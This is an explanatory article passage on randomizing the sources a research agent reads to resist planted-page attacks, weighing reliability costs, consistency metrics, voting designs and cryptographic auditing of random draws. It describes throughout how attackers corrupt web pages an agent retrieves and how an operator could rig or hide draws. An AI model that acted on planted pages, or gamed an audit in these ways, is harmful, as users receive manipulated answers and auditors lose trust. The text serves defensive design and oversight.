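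The success rate per try and the success rate per campaign need separate margins of error. If an attack succeeds in 10 of 200 new runs, the estimate is 5 percent per try, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 9 percent. Over 20 independent tries, the chance of at least one success then ranges from about 42 to 85 percent. A small uncertainty about one try can therefore leave the operator unsure whether a campaign will usually fail or usually succeed.

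Simulating whole campaigns is better than relying on the formula, because real attempts share pages, questions and software versions. In each simulated campaign, the planted pages should stay up between runs, the attacker should receive feedback only as quickly as a real one would, and the operator's monitoring should be able to remove pages. Running the same campaigns against a fixed version of the agent then shows whether randomization delays the first success or reduces the number of affected runs.

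## What unpredictability costs in reliability

A less predictable agent may resist attacks better and still serve its users worse on the many days when nobody attacks. Randomizing what an agent reads has four costs:

- Lower average quality. If the best source is right on 95 percent of questions and the alternatives on 85 percent, drawing an alternative costs 10 percentage points of accuracy.
- Different answers to the same question. Two equally good sources still disagree on some questions, so two users can get opposite answers even if average accuracy stays the same.
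- More lookups and delay. Reading three sources instead of one triples the lookups. If the agent reads them at the same time and each has a 5 percent chance of being slow, 14 percent of runs have to wait for at least one slow source.
- Faults that are harder to reproduce and repair. If an error occurs in 5 percent of runs, an engineer needs 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once, and another 59 clean runs to be equally confident that a repair worked. Running the agent again may not even lead back to the source of a false statement. In the ten reports that Pykälä and Kaski compared, a typical pair contained 678 different combinations of a named entity and the address cited for it, and shared only four.

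### How average success hides inconsistency

An agent that succeeds in 90 percent of runs has a 43 percent chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸), but *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that this calculation is valid only if the runs are independent. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other ten, while another has a 90 percent chance on every task. Both average 90 percent, but the first succeeds eight times in a row on 90 percent of tasks and the second on 43 percent. The first agent's operator can also find the ten tasks it fails and give them to a person.

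Real agents fall between these extremes. On customer-service tasks from 2024, GPT-4o succeeded 61 percent of the time on a single try and succeeded on all of eight tries 25 percent of the time, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). If the runs had been independent and every task had the same chance of success, all eight would have succeeded 2 percent of the time.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of individual runs and completed 47.5 percent of tasks in all 20 runs. For Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.4 and 17.6 percent. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89 percent of tasks at least once but only 11 percent every time.

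### Measures of consistency

Four measures cover most needs:

- Repeated success, written pass^k, is the chance that *k* tries at a task all succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), the test behind the GPT-4o figures, introduced it. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, the estimate is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), averaged over tasks. With eight successes in ten runs, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for two in a row is 62 percent.
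- Outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the success rate on a task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90 percent of the time and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used it on 15 models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task. Consistency was modest even for the newest models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.
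- Intraclass correlation is the share of all variation in results that comes from differences between questions instead of differences between runs. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran 50 research questions 64 times each. GPT-5 with search was more accurate than GPT-4o with search (77 compared with 64 percent) but had a lower correlation (0.50 compared with 0.74). The measure also falls when all questions are equally hard. An agent that is right 99 percent of the time on every question scores close to zero, so operators should not compare scores from different question sets.
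- The disagreement rate is the chance that two runs give different answers. It needs no answer key, which makes it the most useful measure for decisions about people. If an agent approves the same application in 60 percent of runs, two runs disagree 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

### Variation from retrieval and from the model

Randomizing sources adds to the variation agents already show between runs. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) asked an agent deployed by Adobe 739 questions about software products, ten times each. They do not name the agent's model. The agent found the correct page in 61.5 percent of runs. It found the page at least once for 69.4 percent of questions and in all ten runs for 50.9 percent.

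About a quarter of all pairs of runs gave answers that differed in meaning. In 44 percent of these pairs, the runs first diverged in how they searched, most often in the number of searches they sent in the first round. In 18 percent, the runs searched the same way and only the final text differed. Some of those answers contradicted each other, for example on whether a user can reset a certain type of test environment. These shares show where two runs first differed, which may not be what changed the answer. A pair with a harmless difference in the first search is attributed to retrieval even if the model's later reasoning caused the answers to differ.

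*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) separates the causes better, though it compares paraphrases of a question rather than identical repeats. When every paraphrase came with the same documents, 67 to 69 percent of answers were consistent. When each paraphrase retrieved its own documents, consistency was 64.9 percent for questions whose paraphrases retrieved similar documents and 41.5 percent for those whose documents differed most. Differences in retrieval therefore lowered consistency by up to 25 percentage points, but about a third of answers were inconsistent even with identical documents.

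Zhai and colleagues made one part of their Qwen3-30B agent random at a time. Two runs gave different answers 51 percent of the time when only the first round of search queries was random, and 62 percent of the time when only the first round of reasoning about the evidence was random. When the randomness was in the third round instead, these figures were 34 percent for searching and 41 percent for reasoning. The test used only 20 questions, so the gap between searching and reasoning is uncertain, but early randomness did more harm in nearly every comparison. An operator who wants a random lookup should probably place it late, as a check on an answer the agent already has.

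The same researchers tested ways to make a larger agent, running Qwen3-235B, more consistent. Making the model write its summaries and reasoning in a fixed format lowered the average variation score from 0.69 to 0.56, and accuracy rose from 24 to 36 percent. Keeping only the search queries that several attempts agreed on lowered variation to 0.62. The fixed format is better for security because it makes the answers more consistent without prescribing the searches, while keeping only agreed queries makes the searches easier to predict. Gupta and colleagues have suggested, but not tested, making the search plan depend only on the question, which would also make the searches easier to predict.

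### When like cases need like answers

Inconsistency is a harm in itself when a rule entitles people to the same result. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund request in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives insurance terms, financial disclosures and explanations of company policy as further examples. An applicant who loses because of an unlucky draw has a legitimate complaint even if every applicant faced the same odds, because eligibility rules require the same outcome for the same facts.

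Models can be inconsistent in such cases even when nobody randomizes their sources. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) drew 500 questions from real court cases and found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes changed their answer about which party should win when asked the identical question again. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* found that individual models changed their recommendation up to 40 percent of the time across five repeats of four difficult hospital cases. Doctors also disagree about these cases, so the variation may reflect real uncertainty, but a patient who sees only one answer will not know about it.

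More capable models are not always more consistent. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested whether models could tell people how urgently they needed care, using 45 cases with ten trials per case. o4-mini-high was right in some trials and wrong in others for 44 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. But o4-mini-high failed every trial for only 9 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo. For each case, GPT-4.5-preview was either right in all ten trials or wrong in all ten.

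Results for everyday advice are better. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) collected ten answers to each of 270 questions and found them consistent for 97.0 percent of questions with GPT 5.5 and 92.2 percent with Claude 4.7.

Variation is acceptable when several answers are equally good, as with restaurant recommendations, or when a person will review the result before acting on it. It is an advantage in a brainstorming tool. For eligibility, legal and medical decisions, the operator should keep the main sources fixed and choose ones that outsiders cannot edit. If randomness is still necessary, the agent can make one random choice for a given set of facts and reuse it in every identical case, but a corrupted choice will then affect all of those cases until someone notices.

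### Designs that contain the cost

To compare how much reliability different designs sacrifice, suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions by reading three of twelve independent sources per question. The three best sources are right 95 percent of the time and the other nine 85 percent. An attacker who knows how the agent selects sources, but not the result of any random draw, corrupts the two sources that will cause the most wrong answers.

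| Design | Right, no attack | Wrong, no attack | Right, under attack | Wrong, under attack | Opposite answers in two runs, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three top sources vote | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One fixed top source and two random sources vote | 97.1% | 2.9% | 60.5% | 39.5% | 4.6% |
| Three random sources vote | 95.7% | 4.3% | 81.9% | 18.1% | 7.2% |
| One fixed top source answers, two random sources check it | 71.6% | 0.1% | 0% | 4.1% | 0% |

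In the last design, the agent refers the question to a person if either check disagrees, which accounts for the remaining questions.

Always reading one core source and choosing the others at random recovers some of the quality and consistency that full randomization loses. But the attacker then knows one source that the agent will certainly read, and after corrupting it needs only one more vote. If outsiders cannot edit the core source, this weakness largely disappears, and the random sources mainly guard against an unexpected break-in.

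Randomizing only the verification suits decisions about people, because two identical cases never get opposite automatic answers. But it sends 28 percent of ordinary questions to a human reviewer. An attacker who corrupts the main source gets few false answers through but can stop nearly all automatic answers. Checking only a random fifth of questions would cut referrals to about 6 percent of ordinary questions, but it would let 81 percent of the attacker's false answers through.

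Another option is to repeat the whole task with separate draws and answer only if the runs agree. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes a diagnostic agent that does this, though without randomized sources. With three runs per case, it answered 51.7 percent of cases, sent the rest to a doctor, and was right in 97.5 percent of those it answered. With ten runs, which took ten times the computation of a single run, it answered 46.3 percent and was right in 99.6 percent of those.

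As with larger votes, taking the majority answer from several randomized runs protects the agent only if most of them avoid planted pages. If every run found the same planted page, their agreement is not evidence that the answer is correct.

Finally, the operator can randomize only for topics that attract attackers. In the example, the three top sources give the most right answers if the chance of attack is below 3.4 percent, the fixed core with random companions is best between 3.4 and 6.1 percent, and three random sources are best above that. These thresholds are far below the 20 percent in the earlier two-source game, partly because voting makes up for some of the weaker sources' errors. If 5 percent of questions concern risky topics, randomizing only those cuts the overall accuracy loss from 3.6 percentage points to about 0.2. But an attack on a topic that the operator wrongly considers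 safe succeeds every time. If the operator misclassifies one in ten attacked questions, the attacker's overall success rate rises from 18 to 26 percent.

### Comparing variants at equal cost

A fair baseline for random checks is a fixed agent that spends the same amount, including the cost of human review. Otherwise, a random check can look valuable merely because it is an extra lookup. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends dividing the total cost, including failed attempts, recovery and review, by the number of successes.

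Suppose each lookup in the example costs 2 cents and each referral $2. The design with random checks then costs about 63 cents per ordinary question, nearly all of it for referrals. Reading all twelve sources and taking a vote costs 24 cents and involves no randomness. The vote is right 99.8 percent of the time without an attack and 96 percent of the time when two sources are corrupt. Random checks make sense only if lookups are much more expensive or the pool is too large to read in full.

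The fixed and randomized agents should each answer the same questions several times. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts the tasks that an agent solves in every run and compares two settings task by task with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two results differ. If 30 questions are solved in every run by only the fixed agent, and 14 by only the randomized agent, the test statistic is (|30 − 14| − 1)² / (30 + 14) = 5.1. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, so the randomized agent is probably less reliable.

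Small differences take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of coding agents on 500 tasks, in which detecting a 2-point gain took about nine runs and detecting a 1-point gain took about 36. An operator could therefore fairly easily measure the 3.6-point loss from randomizing every question, but would have to test the risky topics alone to estimate the 0.2-point loss.

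## Keeping a randomized agent open to audit

When a randomized agent recommends a bad water filter, an auditor cannot tell from the answer alone whether the agent drew an unlucky source, its random number generator was faulty, or the operator picked the source and called it random. Saved copies of the pages show what the agent read, and the published policy and the recorded draw together show why it read them. The auditor also has to establish whether the draw was fair, which is harder because a single rigged draw looks exactly like a fair one.

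The operator can make the agent auditable without weakening its defense. The Stackelberg calculation assumes that attackers know the probabilities, so the operator can publish them. Only the result of each draw has to stay secret, and only until the agent has read the page.

### Committing to a draw in advance

Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes computer scientist Edward Felten's scheme for choosing which airport passengers to search. Each morning, the US airport security agency picks a secret random value and commits to it, for instance by publishing its hash, which fixes the value without revealing it. Officials then roll dice in public to produce a second value, and the sum of the two is the day's key. A published formula combines the key with a passenger's name to decide whether to search that passenger. Nobody outside the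 agency can predict the result during the day. In the evening, the agency reveals its secret value so that passengers can check that the agency followed the formula.

An agent's operator can use the same scheme:

1. Publish the policy. This includes the list of sources in a fixed order, the probability of each, the program that makes the draw, and a rule for what happens if a source is unavailable.
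2. Commit to a seed. The operator generates a secret random number and sends its hash to the auditor, who records the time.
3. Add a public random value that nobody could have known when the operator committed.
4. Draw. The program hashes the seed, the public value and the run's number together, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the agent should read source A in 44 percent of runs and B in the rest, any number below 0.44 means A.
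5. Save every page and search result as the agent received it, with the address and time, and send the auditor a hash of the record.
6. Reveal the seed at the end of the day, and use a new one the next day.
7. Let the auditor check. The revealed seed must match the hash from step 2, each recomputed draw must match the source the agent opened, and each saved record must match its hash.

The public value in step 3 stops the operator from choosing a seed for the results it gives. Suppose the operator wants the agent to read source A in ten particular runs. About one seed in 3,700 produces that result (0.44¹⁰), and a computer can find one in a fraction of a second. The operator cannot do this if the draw also depends on a value that appears after the commitment.

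The seed has to be long, such as 256 random bits, or an attacker could hash every possible seed and look for a match. The operator also should not commit to a draw by publishing the hash of the chosen source's name, because with only twelve sources, an attacker could hash all twelve names.

The draw must also give the same result every time the auditor recomputes it. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019), a draft guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires this. A language model therefore cannot be part of the program that makes the draw. If a model first sorts each question into a topic and the topic determines the probabilities, the log must record the topic as an input.

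An operator can still cheat by leaving out runs. Suppose the policy is to choose between sources A and B with equal probability, but the operator repeats any run that draws B and reports only the second attempt. Source A then appears in 75 percent of the reported runs, and every reported draw passes the check. The operator should therefore number runs consecutively as requests arrive and account for every number.

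### Randomness beacons and verifiable random functions

A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes new random numbers on a schedule. NIST runs a prototype that posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value comes with a number, a time, a digital signature and the hash of the previous value, so even NIST could not change an old value without detection. Lottery results and the last digits of stock prices are simpler public sources. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, the Internet Engineering Task Force uses such sources to select volunteers for its nominating committee.

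The operator has to specify in advance which beacon value to use. A beacon that publishes every minute produces 1,440 values a day, and someone who chooses among them afterwards can probably find one that gives the result they want. If nobody has announced a time beforehand, Kelsey and colleagues recommend using the value from noon Coordinated Universal Time, preferably on the first of the month.

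A dishonest beacon could also choose its numbers. The draft guide addresses this by combining two beacons, each of which commits to a random value that it reveals only in its next release. Neither can adjust its value after seeing the other's, so the combination is unpredictable if at least one is honest. The guide, by Kelsey and colleagues, was still a draft in January 2025, according to its NIST page. A newer beacon, CURBy, takes its randomness from measurements of entangled photons. It succeeded in 99.7 percent of attempts in its first 40 days, according to The Quantum Insider's *NIST-led Team Uses Quantum Mechanics to Make a Factory For Random Numbers*. An operator therefore needs a rule for the occasional missing value.

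A beacon alone is unsuitable for an agent because its numbers are public. An attacker who knows the policy could calculate the draw as soon as the number appears, then edit the selected page before the agent opens it. The operator therefore has to combine the beacon's value with a secret.

A verifiable random function (VRF) provides such a secret without requiring the operator to reveal it later. In the scheme specified in *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, the operator holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For each run number, the function produces a proof and one output that looks random to anyone without the secret key. Anyone can check the proof with the public key, and the operator cannot feasibly prove two different outputs for the same run. Revealing an ordinary seed exposes every draw made with it, but with a VRF the operator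 can release the proof for one disputed run as soon as the agent has read the page and keep all other draws secret.

The operator can calculate a VRF's outputs in advance, so it could keep generating keys until one gives convenient draws. To prevent this, the input should include a beacon value that appears only after the operator has published the public key. The VRF based on RSA encryption guarantees a single output per run only if the key's creator followed the rules for generating it, so Goldberg and colleagues forbid its use where the creator might cheat. Their elliptic-curve version does not have this weakness.

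Used alone, the three tools prevent different kinds of cheating:

| Kind of cheating | Committed seed | Public beacon | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator changes a draw afterwards | Prevented | Prevented, if the operator named the value in advance | Prevented |
| Operator searches for a convenient seed or key | Possible | Prevented | Possible |
| Outsider calculates the draw before the lookup | Prevented | Possible | Prevented |
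| Operator leaves out runs | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Adding a beacon value to a committed seed or a VRF's input prevents the first three.

### Why election officials roll dice in public

Election officials have dealt with the same problem for years. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machines' count and keep sampling until the chance of missing a wrong outcome is below a set limit. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) caps this limit at 5 percent for statewide contests in which officials compare individual ballots with the machines' records.

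In these audits, each Colorado county must upload its list of ballots, the machines' record of every vote and the hashes of both files by 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election. On the thirteenth day, the state holds a public meeting where randomly chosen members of the audience roll a ten-sided die at least 20 times. The digits form a seed, which the state publishes immediately. A public program then uses the seed to select the ballots.

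The records have to be final before anyone rolls the die. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection* (Calandrino, Halderman and Felten) points out that someone who knows the sample and can still change the results will falsify only ballots that nobody will check. Partial knowledge of the sample may be enough. In a simpler method, where each die directly gives one digit of a ballot's number, a cheat might rig one die so that it never shows less than five. The cheat could then safely falsify any ballot whose number contains only digits below five.

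Rolling the dice in public keeps officials from choosing the seed privately, but spectators can miss sleight of hand. Calandrino and colleagues therefore suggest that several participants roll dice at home and bring their numbers in sealed envelopes. A computer combines the numbers into a seed, and anyone can repeat the calculation. One honest participant is enough to make the seed unpredictable. An agent's operator, its auditor and a customer group could produce the public value in step 3 the same way.

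These audits are now routine. Colorado published the seed and the open-source selection software for its 2025 election audit, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). In November 2026, Georgia rolled 20 dice to begin a record 20 audits, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026).

Election officials can publish the seed at once because the ballots are already in sealed containers. An agent's operator cannot stop others from changing web pages, so the operator has to keep the seed secret until the agent has saved the pages.

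The election procedure does suit a later step, when an auditor who cannot inspect every run chooses which to examine. The operator sends a hash of the finished logs before the auditor rolls dice to select runs, because an operator who already knew the sample could falsify the other records without being caught. If 1 percent of the records are false, a sample of about 300 runs has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, by the same formula as for rarely retrieved pages.

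### Testing draws by counting

An auditor with the seed can recompute every draw, and one unexplained mismatch proves that something went wrong. Without the seed, the auditor has to compare how often the agent read each source with the promised probabilities. The number of runs this requires is approximately:

*n* = [(1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Here *p*₀ is the promised probability and *p*₁ is the actual probability the auditor wants to be able to detect. The value 1.96 gives a 5 percent chance of suspecting an honest agent (the significance level), and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of catching a dishonest one (the power).

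If the operator promises 50 percent but the agent reads the source 60 percent of the time, the formula gives 194 runs, or about 200. In 200 runs, the auditor should be suspicious if the source appears at least 115 times or at most 85 times. An honest agent produces such a count about 4 percent of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 60 percent does so about 79 percent of the time. Smaller differences take far more runs to detect, about 780 for a true rate of 55 percent and about 19,600 for 51 percent.

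Correct totals do not rule out a predictable order, such as the frequent switching that Foster found in language models. The auditor should also count how often consecutive runs use different sources. In 200 fair, independent draws, the source usually changes between 86 and 113 times, while strict alternation produces 199 changes.

Testing each topic separately can reveal an operator who follows the policy on average but not on one valuable topic. However, if the auditor tests twelve topics at the 5 percent level, an honest agent has a 46 percent chance of failing at least one test. Lowering the level to 0.4 percent per topic keeps the overall chance of a false alarm near 5 percent.

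Recomputation is the better check whenever the auditor can get the seed, because counting cannot catch an operator who rigs one important run. Neither check measures whether the agent resists attacks, and randomness makes that resistance harder to evaluate.

### Why a seed cannot replay a run

Recomputing a draw identifies the source the agent should have opened, but it does not reproduce the agent's answer. The page may have changed since the original run, and the search engine may return different results. Saved copies solve that problem, but a hosted model's output can still vary at temperature zero because its servers process requests in batches, as Zhai and colleagues noted.

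The AI company Thinking Machines explained the mechanism in September 2025. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The size of a batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers when the server is busy. If two next words are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may change as a result.

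In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A small difference like this could change a research agent's search query and lead it to different pages.

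The researchers then rewrote the model's basic operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. They measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. A standard server handled 1,000 requests in 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42. The researchers had put little effort into optimization. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (March 2026), a page by a company that sells code-editing models, reported an overhead of about 34 percent. The two measurements may come from different set-ups, so they are only weak evidence that the slowdown has shrunk.

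Repeatable inference also depends on using the same hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors can change a model's answers. The effect was especially large in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought. An operator who runs an open-weight model can keep the same model, software and hardware type. An operator who rents a commercial model usually cannot, so they should store every response, including the model's search queries.

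With those records, an auditor can follow the original run step by step without repeating it. The auditor can also give the saved pages to the model 20 times and count how often it reaches the original conclusion. If it does so only twice, that conclusion probably depended more on chance than on the evidence.

Making the model repeatable does little to weaken the defense, because a separate program makes the secret draw. Repeatability removes only accidental variation, which gives an agent little protection, as the attacks on forum pages showed.

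### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. Companies must keep them for at least six months. Many systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit count as high-risk, but an agent that compares water filters normally would not.

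Article 12 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections include both Article 12 and the six-month minimum.

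Randomization does not conflict with Article 12, which requires a record of what happened but not repeatable outputs. The operator should log each draw as an event and keep the seed and saved pages as long as the rest of the log. Article 15 could be harder to meet, because it requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An agent whose average accuracy stays stable can probably meet that requirement. Randomization will be harder to defend if a draw can change whether someone gets a loan, which is another reason to keep the main sources fixed in such decisions.

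### What a public log gives away

The Act requires companies to keep logs but not to publish them. Detailed public logs would help attackers predict later runs. A published policy may reveal only that the agent reads a forum in 40 percent of runs, while the logs would show which thread it usually opens, how it words its queries and when it stops. An attacker could calculate recurrence and coverage from the logs without sending any questions. Delaying publication helps only if the agent's habits change in the meantime.

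The operator can instead publish a hash of each run's record, give the full records to the auditor in confidence, and release only totals for each type of source. Adding a random string to each record before hashing it keeps outsiders from confirming guesses about its contents. If a user disputes an answer, the operator can show that user the record of the run, and the user can hash it and compare the result with the published hash without seeing other users' records.

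An operator can also use cryptography to prove that it followed a rule without revealing all of it. In Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms*, Felten imagines a checkpoint where officers always search people on a secret list and search everyone else with 5 percent probability. Travelers could verify that officers had selected them correctly without learning whether they were on the list or picked by chance. With a similar proof, an operator could show users that the agent had followed the policy without revealing which topics the operator considers risky enough to randomize.
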